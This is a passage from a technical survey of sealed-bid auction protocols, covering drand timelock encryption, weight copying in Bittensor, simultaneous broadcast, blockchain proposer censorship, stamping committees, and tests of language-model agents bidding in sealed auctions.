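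The League reported no disruption between August 2020 and March 2023. That is evidence that bids will open on time, but weak evidence on whether anyone could have read them early, since reading them secretly wouldn't interrupt the service. Gailly and colleagues point out that the servers are spread across continents and hosting companies, with no cloud provider hosting more than 30% of them. Melissaris and Romailler (2025), in *Timelock Encryption*, treat every member as potentially malicious, so the guarantee depends on how many collude, not which ones.

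### Auctions whose own committee decrypts

A blockchain's own operators can also hold the decryption key. Gailly and colleagues mention two such systems, Ferveo and Shutter, in which users encrypt their transactions to a committee that decrypts each one after the chain has recorded it. The committee's work grows with the number of messages, while the League publishes one signature per round regardless of how many bids depend on it.

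ZeroAuction, the deposit-free auction by Zhang and colleagues, uses such a committee. Each bidder sends one encrypted transaction, and the operators decrypt and execute it T blocks after the chain records it. Zhang and colleagues set T to the number of blocks that users already wait before treating a transaction as final (64 on Ethereum), so keeping bids sealed adds no delay.

In exchange, the commit phase can't last longer than T blocks. Each bid opens T blocks after it arrives, so in a longer phase the earliest bids would open while others were still bidding. With 12-second blocks, 64 blocks last about 13 minutes. Bids sealed to the same drand round open together, so the commit phase can last a week.

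Zhang and colleagues considered three alternatives to a committee for keeping transactions sealed. A single trusted authority could fail or cheat, puzzles tie the delay to computing speed, and secure hardware has a record of successful attacks. They chose the committee as the best option, though they don't consider any of the four entirely satisfactory. They also see no clear way to add a committee to a proof-of-work blockchain without changing its security assumptions.

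The number of operators who must be honest depends on the design. Ferveo is meant to stay safe and keep working while less than a third of the operators, counted by voting weight, are faulty or malicious (*System model and assumptions*). An auction on a blockchain run by these operators already depends on that condition, because operators who broke it could also interfere with the record of bids. Using drand for such an auction adds a second group that bidders have to trust. For agents that post to a board with no committee of its own, drand is easier, since the League doesn't have to know that the auction exists.

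The two methods also differ when a rival stops Alice's bid from reaching the board. A committee never decrypts the blocked bid, but a bid sealed to a drand round opens on schedule for anyone who holds a copy. With drand, the rival can therefore keep her out of this auction and read her bid before the next one.

| | Sealed to a drand round | Sealed to the blockchain's operators, as in ZeroAuction |
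|---|---|---|
| When bids open | All at one chosen time | Each one T blocks after it arrives |
| Longest commit phase | No fixed limit | T blocks |
| Who could read bids early | 13 of 23 servers in 2023 | A set number of the operators |
| Work for the key holders | One signature per round | One decryption per message |
| A bid that never reaches the board | Opens for anyone with a copy | Stays sealed |

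Gailly and colleagues also describe a network that would sign statements other than round numbers. A bidder could encrypt to the statement "auction 17 has closed", and the network would sign it only when the auction's smart contract showed that it had. Bids would then stay sealed until bidding ended, even if it ended late. But the network would have to monitor the contract, which the League doesn't do.

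### Bittensor and the problem of copied scores

Participants in Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI services in its own token, TAO, publish scores rather than bids. Some of them chose their scores by reading everyone else's, which is conditioning in the sense used here. To prevent this, Bittensor tried hashed commitments and then moved to drand.

The network consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of service, such as answering prompts or storing data. In a subnet, miners do the work, and validators test it and give each miner a weight, which is a share of the validator's total score. After each tempo (360 blocks, or about 72 minutes), a formula called Yuma Consensus turns the weights into payments. Each validator's weights count in proportion to its stake, which is the TAO it holds plus any that others have delegated to it.

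The formula pays validators for agreeing with one another. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner weights of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The consensus is the highest weight that validators with more than half the stake support, which is 0.20. The formula cuts the first validator's weight to 0.20, so it earns nothing for the extra 0.10. The third validator earns half as much from this miner, per token of stake, as each of the other two. A validator's weights add to 1, so any weight wasted on one miner is missing from another. In a single round, a validator therefore earns the most by setting the consensus weights.

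*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the Opentensor foundation, which developed the network, proves under simplifying assumptions that a validator copying the latest published consensus could earn more than an honest validator, whose own tests would never match the consensus exactly. The copier also saved the cost of testing miners. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that many large copiers earned more per token than honest validators. It warns that in the worst case most validators would copy and a few would do all the testing.

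Some validators may have had little choice but to copy. According to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, a guide from a site that tracks the network, miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake. A new validator can't test those miners, but it needs good results to attract stake, and it can get them by copying.

Banning copiers is difficult because copying is hard to define. In the working paper's example, two validators' weights follow similar patterns, so the first appears to copy the second with a short delay, and the second appears to copy the first with a longer one. An honest validator with a slow connection can also look like a copier. The foundation therefore tried to make copying unprofitable by hiding the weights until they were out of date.

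### What hiding the scores achieves in the model

The working paper proves that copying can lose money when weights are hidden. In its example, all the other validators are honest, and a fair coin toss each round decides which of two weight patterns is correct. A validator that reports the wrong pattern loses at least ε. A copier sees only the previous round's weights, so it is wrong half the time and loses at least ε/2 per round on average. Honest scoring is more profitable than copying if testing the miners costs less than ε/2 per round.

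The argument depends on how often the pattern changes. If it changes with probability p in each round, and a wrong report costs ε, the copier loses about pε per round on average. For example, if a wrong report costs 10 and the pattern changes once in 20 rounds, the copier loses 0.5 per round, so copying is still better if testing costs more than that. The paper's proof covers a single round and leaves the long-run case open.

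To see how copiers would fare, the foundation replayed recorded weights and stakes from 30 subnets over 13,680 blocks in May 2024, which is less than two days. It added an artificial copier, a validator with 5% of the stake that always reported the most recent consensus it could see, and increased how long weights stayed hidden. It then divided the copier's earnings per token by those of the median validator.

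If the ratio is below 1, the copier earns less than the median validator, so token holders have reason to delegate elsewhere. But if the copier's owner stopped copying and delegated its own tokens to an honest validator, it would receive only 82% of what that validator earns, because validators keep 18% by default. Copying therefore remains more profitable for the owner until the ratio falls to 0.82.

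| Copier's earnings per token, relative to the median validator | What it means for the copier | Subnets |
|---|---|---|
| Never below 1 at any delay tested | It does at least as well as the median validator | 10 |
| Below 1 with a long enough delay, but always above 0.82 | It earns less than the median, but more than by delegating | 20 |
| 0.82 or lower | It would do better to delegate | 0 |

On most of the 20 subnets where hiding helped, the copier's earnings stopped falling after about five tempos, or six hours. One tempo brought the ratio below 1 on five subnets, while two others needed 19. Liu, Yu and Steeves, in *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, a 2024 conference poster from the same foundation, report that hiding weights for up to 5,400 blocks reduced the copier's relative earnings by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet. They call this a success, but by the working paper's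 0.82 test the reduction was too small to make copiers stop.

The foundation also changed how validators build up earnings. A validator's claim on a miner's rewards grows gradually, at a rate set by a number called alpha. *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposes "liquid alpha", which makes claims grow faster on miners with a low consensus weight. A validator that notices an improving miner early can then build its claim before the copiers do.

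In a simulation where one miner improved sharply, liquid alpha reduced the copier's share of earnings from 0.0071 to 0.0053. When the miner improved only slightly, the reduction was 6%, and from the eighth round on, liquid alpha helped the copier. The paper also reports tests of liquid alpha on recorded data, but it leaves out the subnets where neither measure penalised copying enough to discourage it.

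The results also depend on which days the foundation used. The second paper covered three days instead of two. With hidden weights alone, subnet 19 needed a delay of 15 tempos in the longer record and nine in the shorter one. For subnet 13, no delay worked in the shorter record, but five tempos were enough in the longer one. A subnet owner who chose a delay from a few days of data could easily choose the wrong one.

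### From hashes to automatic opening

Bittensor first hid weights with salted hash commitments, which each validator had to open itself. According to the working paper, the nonce also stops a copier from using a list of old hashes to recognise weights that a validator has reported before.

If a validator didn't open its commitment, the design kept its weights from the previous round and didn't penalize it. Bittensor's current guide to the feature, *Commit Reveal*, describes how this let validators reveal selectively. They could wait for the others to open their weights, then decide whether to open their own based on how it would affect their agreement score, which affects their pay.

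Time-lock encryption removed validators' choice of whether to open their weights. Accounts differ on when this happened. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates a version with encrypted weights to December 2024, while Bittensor credits automatic opening to version 4. In the current system, a validator submits its weights as before, and the software encrypts them to a drand round. When the League publishes that round's signature, the blockchain decrypts the weights and includes them in the next payment calculation. Validators no longer have to send a second message or stay online.

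Subnets that use the feature depend on the League as well as on Bittensor's own blockchain. If the League stopped signing, their new weights would stay encrypted. If enough League members colluded, they could read the weights early and copy them while they were still current.

### Where copying still pays

Bittensor's own documentation, last updated in August 2026, describes three limits.

When the ranking of miners is stable, hiding weights doesn't help because last week's weights are nearly as good as today's. Bittensor concedes that nothing can prevent copying in this case. It advises subnet owners to keep demanding improvements from miners so that old weights become inaccurate, and to use a newer version of liquid alpha if weights change only about once a week.

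The same limit applies to agents in repeated auctions, where sealing a bid hides only what has changed since the last opening. If an agent bids 41,000 for the same item every week, rivals can predict its next bid from the last one, even if the new bid is well sealed.

The feature is also off by default, and each subnet's owner has to turn it on. The default delay is one tempo, which was enough on only five of the 30 subnets in the foundation's simulation.

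The third limit is that a new miner can lose its place before anyone sees its first weights. A subnet removes miners that perform badly but gives new ones a period of immunity while validators get to know them, and the problem arises when that period is shorter than the delay. In the 2024 data, the two subnets that needed a delay of 19 tempos (6,840 blocks) gave newcomers only 5,000 blocks of immunity. Bittensor tells owners to extend the immunity by as much as they extend the delay. For example, an owner who raises the delay from one tempo to five should raise the immunity from 5,000 blocks to 6,440.

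### Evidence from outside the project

Sealing weights doesn't stop a validator from sending them privately to another, which can then copy them while they are still current. The working paper leaves collusion to future work, but it suggests that a subnet could occasionally give validators test cases with known answers. If one round in 50 contained a test, the penalty for failing it would have to be about 50 times what a validator saves by skipping the work in one round.

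The most detailed outside data come from *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), which analysed 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, a company in the same field. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of wallets could together command a majority. The consensus is a median weighted by stake, so to predict it in such a subnet, a copier would need private messages from only a handful of large validators.

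Lui and Sun's data describe stake and rewards, so they don't show how many validators copy or whether hiding weights reduced the number. Validators' rewards had a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.95 with stake, and about 0.5 with agreement with the consensus. Lui and Sun suggest paying validators more for agreement, partly to discourage copying. That could work on a subnet where weights are hidden and change quickly, because copiers would then disagree with the consensus more often. Where copiers can still match the consensus, it would increase copiers' pay.

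Supporters of the network describe the sealed weights as a success. *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, an article on the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, calls version 3 and a revised consensus formula effective. It also reports that TrustedStake, which delegates tokens for their holders, still keeps a list of approved validators to avoid sending stake to copiers.

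## Closing the bidding without a trusted clock

Sealing a bid protects it only if bidding ends before anyone can unseal it. The League of Entropy publishes its signature on schedule even if an auction is still taking bids, and a puzzle solver may also finish before bidding ends. Every protocol must therefore prevent anyone who can read a bid from getting a new bid accepted.

The rule is about the order of events, so an auction can close three hours late and still satisfy it. An auction that closes exactly on time can break it if an agent opens a bid too early. Suppose bidding closes at noon and Alice's agent has a clock that runs three seconds fast. The agent opens her bid of 41,000 at 11:59:57. Bob reads it and commits to 41,001 two seconds later, which counts because bidding is still open. Alice's agent should have waited for proof that the board had closed instead of trusting its own clock.

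Relying on two clocks can cause the same failure. Ethereum blocks come every 12 seconds, so a seller might close bidding after 200 blocks and seal the bids to the drand round due in 40 minutes. But Ethereum sometimes misses blocks. If it misses five, the 200th block arrives a minute late, while the League still publishes its signature on time. For that minute, anyone can read all the bids and still enter a new one.

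### Late messages and silent bidders

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are bidding, and Alice's agent has seen Carol's commitment but nothing from Bob. Bob may have decided not to bid, his agent may have crashed, or his commitment may still be on its way. If the network can delay messages for any length of time, Alice's agent can't tell these cases apart. Having Bob date his message doesn't help, because he can write any date he likes. Alpos and colleagues conclude that no sealed-bid auction can keep a meaningful deadline on such a network, since an honest bid might never arrive in time.

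If the seller lists all the bidders at the start, the auction doesn't need a deadline. Each agent posts its commitment on the shared board and opens its bid only after it sees a commitment from every bidder on the list. By then every bid is fixed, so no agent can base its bid on another's, even if a message takes a week to arrive.

But one silent bidder can stop this auction for good, and Bob can gain by stalling. Once Alice and Carol have committed their bids, he can watch the market for a day and commit his own only if the price moves in his favor.

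If the seller drops any bidder who hasn't committed within ten minutes, Bob can no longer hold up the others, but the auction now depends on honest commitments arriving in that time. The effect of a late commitment depends on who decides that time is up. If each agent runs its own timer, Alice's may expire first. She then opens her bid, Bob reads it and commits, and Carol accepts his commitment because her timer is still running. If every agent instead waits for a single closing notice on the board and ignores later commitments, a timeout that is too short shuts out a slow bidder, but nobody can commit after reading another bid.

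A shared board can guarantee the order of events without a clock, but it can't also guarantee that every honest bid gets in unless delays have a known limit.

### Simultaneous broadcast

*Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults* (Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1985) introduced simultaneous broadcast, the standard form of the problem. It describes people in a room, each with a blackboard and chalk. The room alternates between an hour of light and an hour of dark. People write in the dark, when nobody can read. When the light comes on, everyone reads all the boards at once, and anything written after that doesn't count. An empty board counts as an empty message. Some people may whisper in the dark to agree on what to write, but they still learn nothing about the boards of people who don't join in.

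The formal definition of simultaneous broadcast changes one condition of ordinary broadcast. The adversary must choose the messages of the parties it controls using only messages from earlier rounds, whereas in ordinary broadcast it can first read what the honest parties sent in the same round.

Encrypting a message in one round and decrypting it in the next doesn't guarantee independent values, because a party can see the others' messages before deciding whether to reveal its own. Chor and colleagues therefore had each party share its secret with the others in advance, as in Pedersen's later scheme. Their version could tolerate only a few dishonest parties, because each additional one doubled the work for every participant, and tolerating 20 multiplied it by about a million. Chor and Rabin (1987), in *Achieving independence in logarithmic number of rounds*, call committing to independent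 values "a significantly harder task than mere agreement".

Later researchers made the protocols faster but also changed the definition of simultaneous broadcast. In *Simultaneous Broadcast Revisited*, Hevia and Micciancio (2006) compared definitions from 1985, 1987 and 2000 and found that the 1985 one, by Chor and colleagues, is the strongest. A protocol that meets only the 2000 definition may therefore not keep bids as independent as the 1985 one requires.

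In a real network, something has to determine when bids are revealed. Faust, Käsper and Lucks, in *Efficient Simultaneous Broadcast*, divide time into rounds using synchronised clocks and disqualify anyone who misses a round. They assume that the adversary always sends its messages last, since messages can arrive at any point within a round. Each bidder shares its secret key among the others once, before the first auction. In each auction, it posts an encrypted bid and, a round later, the decryption. If it withholds the decryption, the others rebuild its key, open the bid and bar the bidder from the next auction. This protocol suits a fixed group of agents that bid against one another repeatedly, as long as fewer than half are corrupt.

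*Universally Composable Simultaneous Broadcast against a Dishonest Majority and Applications* (Arapinis, Kocsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol that tolerates any number of corrupt parties short of all of them. The first sender wakes the others with a special message, which starts a broadcast period of agreed length. Parties seal their messages with time-lock encryption, and everyone discards messages sent outside the period. The period ends even if some parties have sent nothing, and the messages open shortly afterwards. Under an earlier definition by Hevia, the broadcast finished only when every party had sent a value, so a corrupt party could delay it forever.

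The proof assumes a shared clock that ticks only when every honest party has finished the round, and a limit on how many hashes a party can compute between ticks. In a real network, no one can be sure which parties are honest, so the system would have to use timeouts instead of the clock. It would also have to base the hashing limit on a guess about hardware.

### Block numbers and block proposers

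An auction on a blockchain can use block numbers as its clock. If block 200 is the last block for commitments, nobody can dispute whether a commitment was on time, because everyone reads the same chain. Bidders should reveal their bids only once the chain treats block 200 as final. Before that, the chain might replace the block with a version containing a commitment that somebody made after reading the revealed bids.

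The weakness is the proposer, the operator whose turn it is to put forward the next block. It can add its own commitment after all the others have arrived, delay the block, or leave out other bidders' commitments.

The proposer of block 200 can add a commitment after everyone else. It can't read the sealed bids, but it can count them, and it knows the latest market price. *Latency Advantages in Common-Value Auctions* (2025) calls this last-mover advantage the hardest to reduce in a decentralised protocol and notes that spreading the auction over several blocks makes it worse. Participants will spend more on acting later when the last mover can earn more.

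A proposer that delays its block has longer to watch the market. *Let Leaders Play Games* (2026) explains that this is hard to punish because a deliberate delay looks like a slow network. It suggests having two proposers compete to produce the same block. Each tries to get its block to the voting operators before its rival does, and if both blocks collect enough votes, a random draw decides between them. In the paper's model, the slower proposer never delays, and the faster one delays only if it expects its rival's block to arrive just before the voting deadline.

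Sometimes the proposer is also the seller, as in auctions where builders bid to have their block used. *From PBS to ePBS* (2026) compares two designs for these auctions. In the older design, intermediaries determine when bidding ends and what the bidders see, while in the newer one the proposer decides both. The proposer can still delay the close, but only to a limited extent, because keeping the bidding open too long makes its block less likely to become part of the chain.

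The most direct abuse is for a proposer to leave out commitments. A proposer that excludes every rival can win with a bid near zero. In *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions*, Fox, Pai and Resnick (2023) study a bidder who bribes the proposer to exclude rivals. They suggest using several proposers at once and counting any bid that appears in at least one of their blocks. Each bidder offers a conditional tip that is small if several proposers include the bid and large if only one does.

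Suppose a bidder offers each of five proposers a tip of $1 for including the bid, or $50 if only one proposer includes it. Normally all five include it, and the bidder pays $5 in tips. A rival who wants to keep the bid out has to bribe all five, each of whom could earn $50 by being the only one to include it, so the bribes come to at least $250. Fox and colleagues prove that in a second-price auction with one honest bidder, two proposers are enough to make the briber bid normally instead.

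Adding proposers makes it more expensive to exclude a bid, but *Price of Censorship* (2026) points out that it also creates more copies of the same transaction, which take up space on the chain. A large tip can also reveal information about a sealed bid, since bidders will pay more to protect bids on things they value highly.

Garimidi, Neu and Resnick (2025), in *Multiple Concurrent Proposers*, wanted blockchains to guarantee that nobody can exclude selected bids or read them early, and wrote that no major chain had built both guarantees into the way it agrees on blocks. *Cadence* (2026) compares several designs that pursue these goals. In Constellation, a design for the Solana blockchain, a separate group signs for the transactions it has received, which limits what the leader can leave out. Another design, Prefix Consensus, may leave several blocks unprotected after a network disruption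 ends, and one unprotected block at the deadline is enough to lose a bid.

### Lists signed by a quorum

A group of servers can close the bidding by signing a list of the accepted commitments. Each server signs only one list per auction. A bidder opens its bid only after it sees a list that includes its commitment and carries enough signatures.

Suppose there are seven servers, at most two of them are dishonest, and a list of commitments needs five signatures to be valid. Two different valid lists would need ten signatures, so at least three servers would have signed both. At least one of those three would be honest, and honest servers sign only one list. So only one list can be valid, and nobody can add a commitment to it after reading the openings. Five honest servers can also complete the list without the other two.

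Five servers aren't enough if two are dishonest. If a list needs three signatures, the dishonest pair can sign two lists and get a different honest server to sign each. If it needs four, the pair can block every list by refusing to sign.

The servers don't need a clock to keep the list unique, but they have to decide when to stop waiting for commitments. *Pod* (2025) describes a way to agree on a set of bids when message delays have a known limit. If the limit is two seconds and messages actually take 0.2 seconds, agreement takes at most 6.2 seconds. The proof covers open bids, and *Pod* only conjectures that sealed-bid auctions would work on top of the protocol.

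Minaei, Kumaresan and colleagues, in *Scalable Off-Chain Auctions*, use a single auctioneer and fines instead of a quorum. The auctioneer confirms each sealed bid to its bidder and posts a condensed list of all the bids to a smart contract. Bidders open their bids only after the list is posted, so the auctioneer can't add one in response. A bidder missing from the list can challenge the auctioneer, and the contract works out who cheated and fines them. This saves space on the chain and works with more than 1,000 bidders, whereas the system by Tyagi and colleagues filled an Ethereum block with 20 bidders. But the auctioneer can still count the sealed bids and add its own just before it posts the list, and the contract's deadlines depend on block proposers.

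### Why the median stamp is safe

A committee can also certify when each commitment arrived, without agreeing on a list. Each member, or stamper, adds the time on its own clock to the commitment and signs both. The median of the stamps becomes the commitment's official time.

Suppose there are five stampers, two of them dishonest. The three honest ones receive Alice's commitment at slightly different moments and stamp it 11:59:57, 11:59:58 and 12:00:01. The other two can stamp it with any time they like.

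| What the dishonest pair write | All five stamps in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Both an hour early | 11:00:00, 11:00:00, 11:59:57, 11:59:58, 12:00:01 | 11:59:57 |
| One early, one late | 11:00:00, 11:59:57, 11:59:58, 12:00:01, 13:00:00 | 11:59:58 |
| Both an hour late | 11:59:57, 11:59:58, 12:00:01, 13:00:00, 13:00:00 | 12:00:01 |

The median is the third of the five stamps in time order. If at most two stamps are dishonest, at least one of the first three is honest, and so is at least one of the last three. The median therefore lies between the earliest and latest honest stamps, or equals one of them. An average would be less safe, because a single stamp an hour early would move it by 12 minutes.

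A missing stamp has to count as infinitely late. Otherwise Bob could commit at 12:00:10, discard the three accurate stamps and present only the two that his accomplices backdated to 11:59. With the three missing stamps counted as infinitely late, the median is infinitely late too, and the auction rejects his commitment.

The dishonest pair can still decide whether Alice's commitment is on time if the honest stamps fall on both sides of the noon deadline, as they do in the table. To be safe, she has to send it early enough for every honest stamp to fall before noon.

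### A sealed-bid protocol built on stamps

Alpos and colleagues build a complete auction around such a committee. They require four properties, each of which prevents one way of spoiling the auction.

| Property | What happens without it | What provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | A rival bases its bid on another bid's value, its existence or its owner | A commitment sent anonymously under a one-time pseudonym |
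| Simultaneous Release | A proposer excludes all rivals and wins with a bid near zero, or somebody bids after the deadline | The stamps, and a second committee that proposers can't ignore |
| No Free Bid Withdrawal | A bidder reads the other bids and then hides its own | A deposit that the bidder forfeits |
| Auction Participation Efficiency | Losers pay fees to post their bids, so fewer bidders take part | Only the winning bid goes on the chain |

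Simultaneous Release contains the ordering rule. In an earlier summary, Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues (2025) guaranteed only that every honest bid would count if the chain produced a block. A dishonest proposer could avoid this guarantee by putting its own bid in the second-to-last block and then producing no last block. The 2026 version drops the condition that the chain produce a block and adds that late bids don't count.

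The auction runs as follows.

1. The seller registers the auction, its deadline and the block that will settle it. Each bidder pays its reusable deposit and registers the hash of a secret.
2. Alice's agent seals her bid and derives a pseudonym from her secret and the auction number. It adds an anonymous proof that the pseudonym belongs to a depositor, which takes at most about 160 milliseconds to make.
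3. The agent sends all this to the stampers through an anonymous channel. They check the proof, stamp the commitment and reply through the same channel.
4. After the deadline, the agent sends the bid and its stamps to every member of the second committee.
5. Each member ignores bids with a median stamp after the deadline, works out the winner and publishes it.
6. The proposer has to include the highest winning bid that any member published. Otherwise the other operators reject its block.

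The protocol needs only one honest member of the second committee to get the right bid to the proposer, but it also needs an honest majority of stampers and an honest majority of the operators who vote on blocks. If a bidder refuses to open its bid, it can't later prove that it stayed out of the auction, so it can never withdraw its deposit. It could refuse to open bids in up to 3n − 1 auctions before its deposit stops working, where n is the number of auctions that can run at once. If ten can run at once, that is 29 auctions, so the deposit has to be $2,900 for each hidden bid to cost $100.

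Let Δ be the most that two honest clocks can differ and G the longest time a message takes through the anonymous channel. Alice's bid is certain to count if she sends it at least G + Δ before the deadline. An adversary can bypass the channel and may get a bid accepted up to Δ after the deadline, because a stamper's clock may be that far behind Alice's. Her agent should therefore wait at least Δ past the deadline before opening her bid.

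Alpos and colleagues expect G to be between one and four seconds. With G at four seconds, Δ at one second and a noon deadline, Alice has to send her bid by 11:59:55, while an adversary can wait until 12:00:01. The adversary can't read any bids in those six seconds, but it can see the market move, so the protocol shortens its last look at the market without removing it.

Settling can also take longer than the paper suggests. According to the paper, both phases fit into one 12-second block when G is four seconds. But a bidder who skipped earlier auctions has to prove it, and the algorithm makes each member of the second committee wait 4G, or 16 seconds, for the stampers to check for cheating.

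The protocol only partly hides whether a bid exists. The stampers learn that somebody has bid in one of the open auctions, but not which one. If ten commitments arrive while five auctions are open, a rival can't tell whether its auction has ten competitors or none. If only one auction is open, the rival can count the bids exactly. Alpos and colleagues leave open whether any protocol could hide that a bid exists at all. They add that no existing anonymous channel combines strong anonymity, low latency and a guaranteed delivery time. A faster channel leaves the adversary less extra time but makes bidders easier to identify.

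A corrupt majority of stampers could wait until the bids are opened and then backdate a new commitment to before the deadline, which would let an accomplice bid after seeing the opened bids. The paper says such a majority could only deny bidders a valid stamp because the stampers never see the bids, but that holds only until the bids are opened.

The commitment also looks unsafe as published. It is a hash of the bid's transaction and the value that the bidder registered with its deposit, and the registered values are public. Unless the transaction contains something else that is hard to guess, a rival could identify both the bid and the bidder by hashing every possible bid with every registered value. For 10,000 bidders and 100,000 possible bids, that takes only a billion hashes. Adding a fresh nonce to the hash would prevent this.

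### An auction without a leader

Paradigm removes the proposer from the bidding. A fixed group runs the auction, and each member can bid. To tolerate up to f dishonest members, the group needs 3f + 1 in total. For example, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan can run an auction if at most one of them is dishonest.

1. Each of them sends an encrypted bid to the other three. Any two members together can decrypt the bids.
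2. Each signs a list of the bids that arrived on time and sends it to the others.
3. Each forwards all the lists it has received, along with its part of the decryption key.
4. Each works out the winner and signs it. Two signatures confirm a bid, and anyone can post the result to Ethereum.

A bid is valid only if it appears on at least two lists. At most one list comes from a dishonest member, so at least one honest member must have received the bid on time. If Bob sends his bid late, it appears only on his own list and doesn't count.

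Bob could also send his bid on time, but only to Alice. In the third round he reads the other bids. If he wants to win, he adds his bid to his own list, so that it appears on two lists; otherwise he leaves it out, and the bid is void.

But his bid is missing from Carol's and Dan's lists, and a bidder pays a fine for any bid missing from two lists. To avoid the fine, he would have to send the bid to at least two honest members, and then it would count no matter what he did later.

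The fine must exceed the value of being able to cancel. Bob could also bribe Ethereum's proposers to keep the result off the chain, giving him longer to decide, so the fine grows with every block that omits the result. An honest member whose connection fails can incur the same fine. Paradigm reduces this risk by ignoring the list of any member who is missing two or more bids, since that member is either dishonest or cut off.

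The members still need synchronised clocks and a known limit on delays, such as one or two seconds. A member with a faster connection can still bid slightly later than the others in the first round. Outsiders have to send their bids unencrypted to a member, who can read the bids and outbid them. An agent therefore has to be a member or trust one, whereas anyone who pays the deposit can bid in the protocol by Alpos and colleagues.

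### What replaces the clock

Time-lock puzzles and drand make it possible to open bids without the bidders' help, but they don't show which bids arrived in time. An auction that uses them still needs one of the other methods to close the bidding.

| Design | Message delays | Hardware speed | Honest threshold | Block proposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close when every named bidder has committed | No limit needed | Not needed | Not needed, but every bidder must respond | Not needed |
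| Close after a timeout | Honest bids arrive before it expires | Not needed | Not needed if everyone sees the same closing notice | Not needed |
| Close at a block number | Bids reach the proposers in time | Not needed | Enough honest operators to keep the chain's order fixed | Must not exclude bids, delay blocks or add late bids |
| List signed by a quorum | Honest bids arrive before the servers sign | Not needed | More than two thirds of the servers | Not needed to fix the list |
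| Stamping committee (Alpos and colleagues) | Known limits on delays and clock differences | Not needed | A majority of stampers and one member of the second committee | Other operators must reject blocks that omit the winner |
| Leaderless auction (Paradigm) | Known limit between honest members | Not needed | More than two thirds of the members | Needed only to record the result |
| Time-lock puzzle | Bids arrive before anyone can solve the first puzzle | The attacker is no faster than assumed | Not needed | Depends on how bidding closes |
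| drand | Bids arrive before the League signs the round | Not needed | Too few colluding servers to sign early | Depends on how bidding closes |

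## Sealed bidding between language-model agents

The protocols above assume that every agent generates a proper nonce, keeps its bid secret and reveals it on time. A language model works by predicting the next piece of text, which is a poor way to do any of these things. Albayaydh and Zhao pointed out that A2A doesn't protect negotiations from manipulation, and they propose a sealed-bid message format for A2A and a program that enforces it.

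### A sealed-bid format for A2A

A2A messages can carry structured data, so the proposal runs the auction inside ordinary A2A messages.

1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a bid message containing the auction's number, the bidder's name, the bid and a hash that commits the bidder to it.
2. After the close, each bidder sends a reveal message, which repeats the bid and adds the nonce.
3. The auctioneer announces the winner, the price and what each bidder pays.

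Three rules, which Albayaydh and Zhao call invariants, apply to these messages:

- Nobody except the auctioneer may receive a bid message before the close.
- The auctioneer must charge the winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. For a single item, that is the second-highest bid.
- The bid and nonce in the reveal message must match the earlier hash.

A program checks each message before passing it on. If a message breaks a rule, for example by revealing a bid before the close, the program returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is legal but looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the last one, the program delivers it with a note. It also logs every message.

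### Who can read the bids

Each bidder sends its bid in plain text along with the bid's hash, so the auctioneer can read the bid as it arrives, as can anyone who runs the checking program or has access to its log. The hash only stops a bidder from changing its bid later. A signature on the bid message would do the same, since the auctioneer already has the original bid.

In the second-price example with values of 5 and 10, the auctioneer can read both bids, enter a bid of 9 under a false name with a valid hash and nonce, and charge the winner 9. This breaks none of the three rules, because no other bidder received a bid message, the price is the second-highest bid, and every hash matches. If the checking program has seen all the bids, it could stop a cruder fraud in which the auctioneer charges 9 when nobody bid 9.

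The hash would be more useful if the bid message carried nothing else and the auctioneer published all the hashes before anyone opened a bid. Neither the auctioneer nor the checking program could then read a bid in time to use it. The hash would also have to cover the bidder's name and the auction number, because the published rule lists only the bid and the nonce. The auction would need a way to deal with bidders that refuse to reveal, which matters less in the original version because the auctioneer already holds every bid.

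### The auction test

In the second-price auction test by Albayaydh and Zhao, three bidders using the same model had values of 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the value of 90 won all 60 auctions, 30 with each of two small Llama models. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so once in 30 trials, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100.

The right bidder won every time, but this is weak evidence because the values were so far apart. A bid of 75 beat a rival with a value of 65, but it would have lost to a truthful rival with a value of 80. A bid of 100 did no harm here, but against a rival bid of 95 the bidder would have paid 95 for something worth 90.

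The test also provides no evidence on whether the seal works, because every trial used both the message format and the checking program, and no agent had a chance to read a rival's bid early. One company hosted both models, and the paper didn't measure how much delay or cost the checking program adds.

In a separate bargaining test, Albayaydh and Zhao compared results with the checking program on and off. Two agents divided two goods by taking turns making open offers, so the test did not involve sealed bids. Efficiency, the share of the possible gains that the agents achieved, varied less with the program on. Its standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for the smaller model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the larger one. Average efficiency changed little, rising from 0.758 to 0.782 for the smaller model and falling from 0.835 to 0.828 for the larger.

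### How agents bid when they can't see each other

Experiments usually keep bids secret without cryptography, by sending each bidder's prompt to the model separately. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2026) tests five models this way and compares their bids with human bids reconstructed from statistics in published experiments. It measures error as the average distance between the actual bids and the theoretically best ones, as a percentage of the average best bid.

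| Auction with three model bidders | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, sealed | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, sealed | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, sealed, with related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 53.1% |
| Rising clock, with related values | 3.5% | 0.8% | No usable bids | Too few bids |

GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory recommends in the sealed auctions. The other two models made large errors, and GPT-4o often erred in the opposite direction from people. In the second-price auction, 81% of its wrong bids were below what the item was worth to it, while about 92% of people's wrong bids were above. All these models are at least a year old, so newer ones may bid better.

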